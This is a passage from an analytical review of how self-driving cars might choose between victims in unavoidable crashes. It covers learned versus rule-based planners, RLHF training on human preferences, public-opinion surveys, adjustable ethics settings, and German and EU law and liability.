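Another of their comparisons suggests that steering mattered more than learning. Chae and colleagues had earlier used reinforcement learning to train a program that could only brake. With 0.9 seconds to impact, it hit the pedestrian in 61% of trials, while Porav and Newman's program, which also used reinforcement learning but could steer, hit the pedestrian in 1.4%. The two simulations differed in other ways too, but the ability to steer probably explains much of the gap.

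The same figures show that many of these "imminent" collisions were avoidable. Porav and Newman's program hit the pedestrian in 22% of trials with half a second to impact, in 5% with three-quarters of a second, and in none with 1.1 seconds or more.

Machine learning can also help a planner by improving its forecasts, without choosing the manoeuvre itself. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* describes a planner that still chooses manoeuvres with an explicit cost function but uses an improved network to predict other vehicles' paths. The network's "attention" module gives more weight to the past positions that matter most for the forecast. Total harm fell by 19% and the share of scenarios that the planner completed rose from 71% to 78%, but harm to pedestrians and cyclists rose from 3.11 to 3.45.

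The revised planner has a new term in its cost function as well as better forecasts, so the improvement may not come from the forecasts. The term is supposed to apply only when total risk exceeds a threshold. As printed, however, the threshold is that total divided by the number of road users, so the total always exceeds it when several people are nearby. In effect, the term adds extra weight to total risk, which the paper gives as a possible reason why pedestrians and cyclists fared worse. The two changes weren't tested separately, so nobody can tell how much each contributed, and the study is weaker evidence for better prediction than its 19% figure suggests.

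### A learned policy checked by a formula

*How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) combines a learned program with a fixed one. In its scenario, three vehicles are driving in a line, with the AV in the middle, when the first makes an emergency stop. The first vehicle warns the others by radio, but the message takes time to arrive and process, so in the standard case the AV reacts after 0.5 seconds and the last vehicle after 0.8 seconds. The last vehicle then brakes as hard as it can. The AV cannot steer. If it brakes hard, the vehicle behind may run into it, and if it brakes gently, it may run into the vehicle in front.

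The harm to each vehicle in a collision depends on the masses and on the difference in speed:

harm to A = B's mass / (A's mass + B's mass) × (speed difference)²

The harms to the two vehicles add up to the square of the speed difference. The AV follows the utilitarian rule of minimizing total harm across all three vehicles.

An earlier formula by Sidorenko and colleagues gives the constant braking rate with the lowest total harm. A learned program can vary its braking from moment to moment. The hybrid method chooses between them as follows:

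1. Calculate the best constant braking rate and the total harm it would cause.
2. Simulate what the learned program would do, and add up the harm.
3. Follow the learned program if its harm is no higher. Otherwise, brake at the constant rate.

Wang and colleagues ran two tests, with gaps of 5 to 10 m between the vehicles. The learned program in the first test was only partly trained. The hybrids in the second test used programs trained with two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO.

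| Test | Method | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 scenarios | Formula alone | 85.3% | 9.85 |
| | Partly trained program alone | 74.7% | 12.23 |
| | Hybrid of the two | 59.9% | 7.36 |
| 10,000 scenarios | AV brakes as hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.59 |
| | Formula alone | 85.2% | 9.88 |
| | Hybrid with SAC | 59.0% | 5.70 |
| | Hybrid with PPO | 59.7% | 5.62 |

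Like Pickering and Burnham's utilitarian car, the hybrid was very unlikely to score worse than the alternatives, because it chose using the same simulation that scored it. On a real road, it would have to rely on the brake and speed data other vehicles reported, and an error in that data could make it choose the worse option.

In the first test, Wang and colleagues deliberately stopped the training early to represent a flawed program. The partly trained program avoided more collisions than the formula but caused more harm on average, so its remaining collisions must have been worse. The hybrid corrected this, which is useful because engineers cannot easily tell in advance where a learned program will fail. But the test does not show that a fully trained program needs the formula. In a separate comparison, both fully trained programs caused less harm than the formula on average, whatever the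 total gap between the vehicles.

Most of the improvement over hard braking came from the rule rather than from learning. The formula alone reduced average harm by 71%, and the hybrids reduced it by 83%. The hybrids still caused about 42% less harm than the formula, which is substantial. But here too, the learned program had more braking options, because the formula can only brake at a constant rate. A conventional program that searched two-stage patterns, such as braking gently and then hard, might achieve some of the same gain.

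Some of these crashes were unavoidable. In the standard case, the first vehicle brakes from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² and stops after 33 m. The last vehicle starts at the same speed and brakes equally hard, but it travels 16 m before it reacts, so it stops after 49 m. If the gaps in front of and behind the AV add up to less than 16 m, as they do when each is 7 m, there will be a collision whatever the AV does. But the collision rate fell from 94% to 59%, so more than a third of the crashes under hard braking were avoidable.

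The collisions were also fairly mild. The hybrids' average harm corresponds to a speed difference of roughly 3 or 4 m/s in a typical collision, and each vehicle's speed changes by only part of that. Both are far below Evans and colleagues' 10.6 m/s threshold for severe injury in a rear crash. Better braking would probably prevent many more minor injuries than deaths in this setting.

The SAC and PPO training algorithms sometimes produced different behaviour. In one scenario, the AV started 5 m behind the vehicle in front and 9 m ahead of the vehicle behind. The program trained with PPO accelerated briefly before braking hard, which kept it further from the vehicle behind. The one trained with SAC slowed down most of the time and kept further from the vehicle in front. Both had the same reward, so the choice of algorithm changed who was in more danger. A regulator who approved only the reward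 would not have known which behaviour to expect.

### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written reward with one learned from people's choices. Mbrice and colleagues used it in 2026 to train their "Ethical Decision Head", the program described earlier that holds its course or swerves left or right.

They used 160 of their 200 crash scenarios for training and 40 for testing. The program receives each scenario as 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions. It makes one choice per scenario. There is no simulated driving and no calculation of injuries.

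Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethics, compared pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each manoeuvre a score that would predict these choices:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is higher by 2, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The driving program then learns to maximise a combined reward:

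total reward = 0.3 × basic safety reward + 0.7 × learned score + switch × explicit moral penalty

The switch for explicit penalties, such as the Kantian one described earlier, is 0 by default, so human preferences supplied most of the reward.

Mbrice and colleagues judged the program's choices against the utilitarian label, the manoeuvre with the fewest pedestrian casualties. After two million training steps, the program matched the label in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When they removed the human feedback and trained the program directly on a reward calculated from the scenario, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

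They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction more than minimising casualties, and that the program learned this preference accurately. In their view, the program "did not fail to learn ethics" but learned ethics as people practise it.

### Did the raters really reward self-sacrifice?

The program's mistakes look more like a failure to learn one maneuver than a moral preference. Half of the utilitarian labels are "swerve left", as noted earlier, but the program trained on human feedback never swerved left, which capped its accuracy at about 50%. If the 40 test scenarios had the same mix of labels, about 20 of them called for a left swerve, and the program must have been right in 17 of the other 20. It had apparently learned to tell when to hold its course and when to swerve right.

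Self-sacrifice would not normally lower the score, because the label doesn't count harm to passengers. A preference for inaction also explains the behavior poorly, because a program that had learned to avoid intervening should have rarely swerved in either direction, but this one often swerved right.

The explanation could work if right swerves usually hit a barrier and left swerves usually hit a smaller group of pedestrians. Raters who disliked redirecting harm towards people, but admired a driver who accepted the harm instead, would then favour right swerves and reject left ones. But Mbrice and colleagues do not report what lay on each side or count how often the raters themselves chose self-sacrifice. They infer the raters' preferences largely from the program's behaviour.

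Their results suggest a technical cause. In one graph, the learned score levels off at a high value while the true utilitarian reward keeps falling. They describe this in the caption as overfitting, meaning that the reward model had learned accidental features of the raters' choices instead of a general pattern. This would not be surprising with only two raters. For comparison, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a system that learned from 18 million paired choices by 1.3 million people.

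The gap between 42.5% and 90.3% is also less precise than it looks. With 40 test scenarios, the lower figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so it might not be worse than always swerving left. The higher figure is a peak during training and may come from a different kind of measurement, since no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%. The gap is still too large to be due to chance alone. Human feedback made the program less utilitarian, but the study does not show whether the raters' values or the small amount of data caused this.

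Even 90.3% is a poor result for this task. The program's input includes the number of pedestrians in each direction, and the label is the direction with the fewest. Code that compared the three numbers would always be right, except in ties. Machine learning could help if the car had to estimate the number of casualties from camera images, but here the scenario includes that number.

The Kantian version of the experiment does not help settle the matter, because the program only had to learn to hold its course every time. Mbrice and colleagues accept that this did not test moral reasoning and use it to check that training was stable, but a program that could not tell one scenario from another would also pass. The training without human feedback is a better check, because that program did learn to swerve left. This suggests that the learned reward caused the problem.

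A fairer test of RLHF would measure whether the program agrees with its raters in new scenarios, because if people disagree with utilitarianism, a program that learns from them should score badly on a utilitarian test. Even a perfect score on the fairer test would show only that the program had learned what its raters prefer, which may not be right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to benchmarks that use survey data as a proxy for moral facts, and the same objection applies to a reward built from people's preferences.

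### Learning reasons instead of scores

A learned score does not show why one manoeuvre scored higher than another. In a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) tries to fix this by having a program learn explicit reasons. The test takes place in a small grid world rather than on a road. An agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge, and it may push other people off the bridge if it collides with them. Someone may also fall into the water and drown unless the agent rescues them.

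The agent starts without moral rules. When it does something wrong, a "moral judge" tells it which duty it neglected and which fact created that duty. The agent adds this to its list of rules, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" or "if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off". The judge also teaches it which rule takes priority. Separate networks learn, through reinforcement learning, how to carry out a rescue and which steps would push someone. A person can read the list and see which rule the agent is following at any moment.

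The judge in these experiments is a program with fixed rules, so the morality still comes from the designer. The judge ranks rescuing people above not pushing someone. Lawlor would presumably reverse that order, because Lawlor thinks a car should not endanger people in safe places to save others. The car could learn the reversed order from a different judge.

Dargasz compared this agent with one trained on a single reward that combined delivery, rescues and a penalty for pushing people. Each agent ran 1,000 times.

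| | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which someone fell in | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

Both agents rescued someone in every run in which a rescue was needed. The reward-trained agent made more rescues because it had learned where the person would fall in and waited there, while the reason-based agent often finished its delivery first. More importantly, the reason-based agent pushed someone off the bridge in all 44 runs where its two duties conflicted. The reward-trained agent had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the swimmer in time. The reason-based agent missed this option because it ranked one duty above the other instead of looking for a way to fulfil both.

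A strict ranking also ignores probabilities. In another test, every run began with the two duties in conflict, and a collision on the bridge had a 50% chance of pushing the person in. When the swimmer had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent completed 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed 456 people. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, the agent followed the same rule even though the case for it was much weaker. It completed only 413 rescues and still pushed 450 people.

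The reward-trained agent also has limits. The method for setting its reward requires a complete list of possible situations and an environment where each action has a predictable result, neither of which is available in traffic.

In a version of the thesis's test with two bridges, a person permanently blocked the shorter route. Dargasz first trained the agent to make deliveries, then added a "shield" that stopped it from pushing anyone. The agent kept trying to use the blocked bridge, the shield kept stopping it, and the agent made no deliveries in 1,000 runs. When the shield was active during training, the agent learned to use the other bridge and delivered every time without pushing anyone. A hybrid car may likewise obey a moral constraint but no longer drive properly if an engineer adds the constraint after the driving program is finished.

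### What learning added in each design

| Design | What improved | Compared with | Were the crashes unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner with ethical cost (Li and Okhrin) | 82% less risk to others | The same kind of learned program with no risk cost | No, everyday traffic |
| Learned braking and steering (Porav and Newman) | Lower risk to pedestrians in most tests | Braking in a straight line | Many were avoidable by steering |
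| Learned braking checked by a formula (Wang and colleagues) | About 42% less harm | The best constant braking rate | Some were, but over a third of those under hard braking were not |
| Human feedback (Mbrice and colleagues) | Nothing: 42.5% agreement with the utilitarian label | 90.3% without human feedback | Yes, by stipulation |
| Learned reasons (Dargasz) | Reasons that people can inspect, but 44 people pushed | A reward-trained agent that pushed nobody | No, waiting one step was enough |

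Learning helped most where a person had already decided what counted as harm and the program only had to find a good manoeuvre. This is hard for conventional software when the best response changes from moment to moment, as in the three-vehicle case. The results do not yet show how much of the gain depends on learning, because none of the cars that used it was compared with a conventional planner that had the same rule and choice of manoeuvres.

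The case for learning the rule itself is much weaker. Mbrice and colleagues' experiment is too small to be evidence against RLHF in general, but it gives no reason to prefer a learned rule to a written one. If a written rule leads to a bad decision, an engineer can find the line responsible and change it. With a learned score, the engineer first has to work out whether the raters wanted that decision or the program learned their preferences incorrectly, and in this experiment that was still unclear after two million training steps.

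## Who should choose the rule?

Even when a car learns its rule from people, someone has to choose which people. An owner, a manufacturer or a legislature could choose the rule, and any of them might try to follow the public's wishes. But people want different things depending on whether they are judging a car, buying it or riding in it.

### What people want for others and for themselves

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents conducted in 2015. The surveys had 1,928 participants in total, according to *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the study.

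| Participants | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should it sacrifice its passenger to save a single pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative, or one that would protect you both? (1–100) | Medians of 19 and 50 |
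| 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Medians of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for your own |
| 376 | Should the law make a car sacrifice its passenger to save ten people? (0–100) | Average of about 40 |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a car if the government makes it minimise casualties, and if it does not? | Medians of 21 and 59 |

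Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which people want other cars to minimise casualties, but each person has a reason to ride in one that protects its passengers. A law could require all self-driving cars to minimise casualties, but participants disliked that idea and said it would make them less likely to buy one. If they acted on this, the delay in adopting safer cars might cause more deaths than the rule prevented.

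Bonnefon and colleagues caution that these were opinions about a new issue and might not last. Participants were also predicting how they would shop for a car that nobody could yet buy. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, and someone taking a ten-minute ride may care less about the car's crash rule than an owner would.

The conflict looks milder when death is not certain. De Melo and colleagues had people program a car to either hit a wall, endangering the driver, or hit five pedestrians. Most chose the wall. In an experiment with 276 people, participants chose the wall more often as the pedestrians' risk of serious injury rose, and less often as the driver's risk rose.

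Another 111 people set the level of pedestrian risk at which their car should switch to the wall. On average, they set it below the driver's risk, so they would accept a larger risk to themselves to spare five pedestrians a smaller one each. But a car that minimised expected injuries would switch as soon as each pedestrian's risk exceeded a fifth of the driver's. The average also obscures disagreement, because people who always chose the wall were counted as 0% and people who never did as 100%.

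Krügel and Matthias Uhl found a similar willingness in everyday traffic. They asked 1,807 people in Germany where a self-driving car should drive between two other vehicles. A collision would kill everyone involved, but it was very unlikely, and least likely if the car stayed in the middle. On average, participants still moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people. The study's regression implies that they moved it about 9 steps further on a 99-step scale when one vehicle held five people and the other held one than when each held one. Participants who imagined themselves inside the self-driving car moved it about 8 steps, although this raised their own risk of death.

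Krügel and Uhl started with a representative sample of 4,104 people, but more than half did not answer both control questions correctly and dropped out. Those who remained may understand risk better than most Germans do. They also faced no real danger when accepting a small risk in an imaginary lane.

Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China whether they would design or buy cars that followed each of four rules.

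| Rule | Would design it | Would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed: protect the passenger first, otherwise save the greater number | 84% | 77% |
| Maximin | 58% | 56% |
| Utilitarian | 56% | 44% |
| Egoist | 39% | 42% |

When participants had to pick one car to buy, 69% picked the mixed rule. Yet the mixed rule does the same thing as the egoist rule whenever the passenger's life is at stake, and adds only an instruction for cases where everyone in danger is a pedestrian. That instruction may have reassured people, but the wording and order of the options probably helped too. The study describes the egoist car as sacrificing pedestrians and the mixed car as giving priority to its passenger. Every participant also saw the mixed rule last, after three rules with more obvious drawbacks.

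### Differences between countries and between experts

The largest survey is the Moral Machine, a website that shows users a car with failed brakes and asks them to choose who dies. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Users most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared the younger group about three times in four, 49 percentage points more often than the older one. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for keeping the car on course.

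Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their users' answers. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. A "Southern" cluster, made up of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French ties, more strongly favoured the young, women and physically fit people. Users in individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save the larger group. Those in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in more unequal countries gave more priority to people of high status.

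These users were volunteers, not a representative sample of any country. They also had no way to say that a car should ignore age, except by ignoring it in their own choices. The website told them exactly who was in danger and who would die, which a real car could not know.

The people who build and regulate self-driving cars don't agree either. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had worked directly on developing autonomous vehicles. In one scenario, a boulder falls in front of a car, which can either hit the boulder and kill the passenger or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. In another, the car must hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewers then changed details, such as the number of people in danger, to see whether the experts changed their minds.

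Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives saved, and ten thought obeying the rules of the road mattered most. Eight insisted that the car should not endanger a pedestrian on the pavement to save its passengers, even if there were more passengers, because they had accepted the risk of travelling. Three would always protect the passengers. Five thought a person's character or value to society should count. The groups overlap, and Milford and colleagues recruited some participants through others, so the numbers are a better guide to the range of opinion than to how common each view is.

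### Should preferences bind designers?

Awad and colleagues argue that even a rule all ethicists accepted would be useless if the public rejected it and kept driving themselves. But they don't think policymakers have to follow public opinion. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a driving program trained on the judgements of a representative sample could help build consensus.

The surveys make it hard to say what following people's preferences would mean. The same people approve of one rule as citizens and prefer another as buyers, and a designer can't satisfy both preferences with the same car. People's answers may also change with the wording of the question, as they probably did in Sui's study. The problem is worse when a program learns from very few people, such as the two raters who trained Mbrice and colleagues' program.

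An average preference doesn't show that people agree, either. Moral Machine users tended to spare executives over homeless people, but this gives a homeless person no reason to accept a greater risk of being hit. The preference for sparing children is harder to dismiss. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child in a dilemma, and a regulator who forbids cars from considering age will have to explain why. One possible reason is that every pedestrian has an equal claim not to be hit, regardless of what most people prefer.

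Preferences seem more useful for choosing between rules that are already defensible. A survey could help decide how much extra room a car should give cyclists when that moves it closer to oncoming drivers, because reasonable people can disagree about this and most people sometimes cycle and sometimes drive. Manufacturers could also use surveys to identify rules that people will not accept, but a survey cannot show that a rule is fair to the people it puts in danger.

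### One setting for everyone

Gogoll and Müller want the state to require every car to have an ethics setting, a rule fixed before any crash, that minimises harm. They argue that letting owners choose would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all of them do.

In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper, Pan (2022) describes a collision between a car carrying one person and a car carrying two, in which everybody in one of the cars must die. Each of the three people is equally likely to be the one alone. If both cars minimise harm, the lone occupant always dies. If both are selfish and each is equally likely to decide the outcome, an average of 1.5 people die.

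These assumptions are enough to work out the risk for one of the three, Johanna, in each such dilemma:

| | Others minimise harm | Others are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna's car is selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

For example, if everyone else minimises harm, a selfish setting fails to save Johanna only when she is alone (a 1/3 chance) and the other car's setting determines the outcome (a 1/2 chance), so her risk is 1/6. Whatever the others choose, a selfish setting lowers her risk by 1/6. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is 1/2 instead of 1/3, so all three would be better off with a mandatory harm-minimising setting.

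The result depends on people taking turns being alone. Someone who always drove alone would die in all of these dilemmas under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish. The mandatory setting is better only for people who are alone in fewer than half of their dilemmas. The earlier problem was similar, since people who walk everywhere never benefit from a car that swerves to save its passengers.

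De Melo and colleagues tested whether people become selfish. They told 200 participants how others had behaved in the same situation, then had them program a car for a case where the driver's risk was 90%. Participants chose the wall more often if others usually had, but many chose it even when others usually hadn't. This is evidence against the prediction that everyone will end up with a selfish setting. However, nobody was in real danger, and the other "drivers" were a computer script. The experiment also offers some support for a common rule, since people seem more willing to accept a risk when others do.

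Even if the prisoner's dilemma is real, it does not show which rule the state should require for all cars. Lawlor's rule against endangering people in safe places would also stop owners from choosing selfishly, and it would protect pedestrians better.

### A setting for each owner

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explore the opposite arrangement. A passenger would turn a knob to "altruistic", "impartial" or "egoistic", and the car would apply that choice in an unavoidable collision. A finer version of the knob sets a weight for the passenger's life between 0 and 1, and the other person's weight is whatever remains. The car compares two numbers and takes the option with the lower one:

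- cost of swerving = passenger's weight × probability that swerving kills the passenger
- cost of going straight = other person's weight × probability that going straight kills the other person

Suppose the passenger's weight is 0.6 and the pedestrian's is 0.4. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk falls to 70%, the weighted risk of going straight drops to 0.28, and the car hits the pedestrian even though swerving is less likely to kill someone.

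A small turn of the knob can greatly change the risk of death the car will accept for its passenger. The table shows the highest risk it will accept when going straight would certainly kill a pedestrian.

| Passenger's weight | Highest risk to the passenger |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should allow the most selfish settings, and suggest that each legal system should set a limit. They think the knob, kept within that limit, could make people more willing to use self-driving cars and let them change the setting when, for instance, a child is on board. De Melo and colleagues also favour giving owners some control within a range set by the government and the manufacturer.

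Letting a car's owner choose the rule with a knob is in the spirit of Millar's comparison with end-of-life decisions. But a patient decides about their own life, while the car's owner also decides about the life of a pedestrian who has no say. The comparison supports letting people take more risk themselves, but not letting them shift risk onto others. A knob would also be awkward in a robotaxi, where strangers might share a ride and want different settings.

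*Here's a Terrible Idea*, a 2014 essay by Lin, opposes adjustable ethics settings. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings and argues for having none. Neither owners nor the state would then have to choose victims, but the car would still have to respond to a crash in some way. If every car braked in its lane, for example, they would all in effect have the same setting, chosen by the manufacturer.

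### What the law requires

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 non-binding rules in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. Rule 9 contains the ban on personal distinctions mentioned earlier and forbids offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

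Awad and colleagues think this leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Milford and colleagues think the Commission rejected that idea, and cite Rule 2, which they translate as "protecting people takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations". But the German word there, *Nützlichkeitserwägungen*, means considerations of usefulness, such as convenience or cost, so Rule 2 is not about utilitarianism as a moral theory. Rule 9 is more relevant. It seems to allow a car to hit the smaller number of people when everyone involved is already in danger, but not to swerve into a bystander. The Commission acknowledges in its report that its members did not fully agree about cases in which several people are already in danger.

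Germany's Autonomous Driving Act made part of this binding in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a self-driving car's accident-avoidance system to avoid and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid all harm, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weight them by personal characteristics. The section does not mention the number of people at risk or people who are uninvolved. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) describes the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

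In 2020, the European Commission's expert group published the advice that Geisslinger followed, which is also non-binding. The group doubted that anyone could regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash. It considered that behaviour acceptable if it results from how the car distributes risk at all times, and if that distribution aims to make roads safer and protect different kinds of road user more equally.

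EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets binding technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, repeats the German ban on weighting by personal characteristics. Under the regulation, a car also must not put the lives of people inside it above the lives of people outside, and its strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should account for how vulnerable the other road users are.

Other texts are more general:

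- **United Nations:** Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which still need a driver ready to take over. The system must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another.
- **Britain:** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
- **United States:** In voluntary guidance from 2016, NHTSA asked manufacturers to explain how they had dealt with ethical considerations. Its 2017 guidance dropped the request.
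- **China:** Shenzhen's 2022 regulations make the owner or manager of a driverless car pay for accidents that are the car's fault, and let them recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame.

None of these four tells a car how to choose between victims.

### Which algorithms would be legal?

The table applies a plain reading of the German and EU texts to the main rules. "Open" means the text does not settle the question.

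| Rule | German Commission (advice) | German act | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths, using age and sex to predict survival | No | No | No |
| Minimise injuries, counting everyone equally | Perhaps, but not by hitting uninvolved people | Open | Open |
| Never change course, even if the next lane is empty | No | No | No |
| Always protect the passenger | Not by hitting uninvolved people | Open | No |
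| Never swerve into a bystander | Yes | Open | Open |
| Share risk without using personal characteristics | Probably | Probably | Probably |

The simulation by Kumfer and Burgess would need different inputs, because its cars predicted survival from age and sex. Pickering and Burnham's harm-minimising car gives everyone equal weight, but it steers into pedestrians who would have been safe if it had stayed on course. The Commission's advice forbids this, but the act does not clearly forbid it. Pickering and Burnham's other car, which never changes course, would fail because it hits the barrier even when it could avoid a collision altogether.

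The EU regulation also excludes the mixed rule that Sui's participants liked best, because that rule puts the passenger ahead of any number of pedestrians. An ethical knob could turn only from the middle towards "altruistic", since any weight above 0.5 would favour passengers over the people outside. The regulation contains no equivalent protection for passengers, so it may permit a car that always sacrifices them, though few people would want to ride in one.

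Geisslinger's planner fits these texts fairly well. It distinguishes pedestrians and cyclists from car occupants, but these are roles in traffic rather than personal characteristics. Its responsibility term is a less certain fit. The term gives less weight to people who create danger, which resembles the Commission's distinction between those who create risks and those who are not involved, but it could also count against a vulnerable pedestrian the car is supposed to protect. Helmets are also an unclear case, because wearing one is a choice rather than a fixed trait but is still a fact about the person rather than the vehicle.

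Regulators can check a written cost function for a term that refers to age. Checking a learned program is much harder, because it might respond to height or posture even if no one designed it to. To find out, they would have to test the car in scenes that are identical except for the people in them.

### Who pays, and how that affects the rule

Contissa and colleagues base their case for the knob partly on criminal law. A human driver who kills pedestrians to save their own life can often plead necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape a present danger. The defence may not cover a programmer who writes the same choice into a car, because the programmer is in no danger. Contissa and colleagues think it might cover a passenger who sets the knob, because the passenger's life is at stake.

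It is doubtful that the necessity defence would protect the passenger, who may set the knob months before a collision, when there is no danger. Contissa and colleagues say that choosing in advance removes the distinction between swerving and staying on course, so it is not obvious why the defence should still apply. They also concede that it might not apply when the risk to the passenger is tiny and the other person's death is certain. If the knob allowed an illegal setting, they would hold both the passenger and the manufacturer liable, an argument they credit to Lin.

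Victims can often get compensation without proving that the crash rule was wrong. In Germany the registered keeper of a vehicle is liable regardless of fault, and in Britain the insurer of a self-driving car pays first and can then claim against whoever was responsible. A new EU product liability directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. That should make it easier to sue manufacturers over defective driving software, though a court would still have to decide whether a particular crash rule was a defect.

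Insurers could also influence the choice of rule. Contissa and colleagues expect them to charge more for selfish settings, which put other people at greater risk. Owners would then pay something for shifting risk onto others, but rich owners could easily afford it.

Liability could also give manufacturers a bad incentive to value people by their income. Where compensation depends on lost earnings, killing a high earner costs more than killing someone with a low income, so a manufacturer that programmed its cars to minimise expected payouts would favour high earners, even if the software could only estimate income from the neighbourhood. The German and EU bans on weighting by personal characteristics would rule out using a person's income directly, but it is less clear whether they also cover an estimate based on the neighbourhood.
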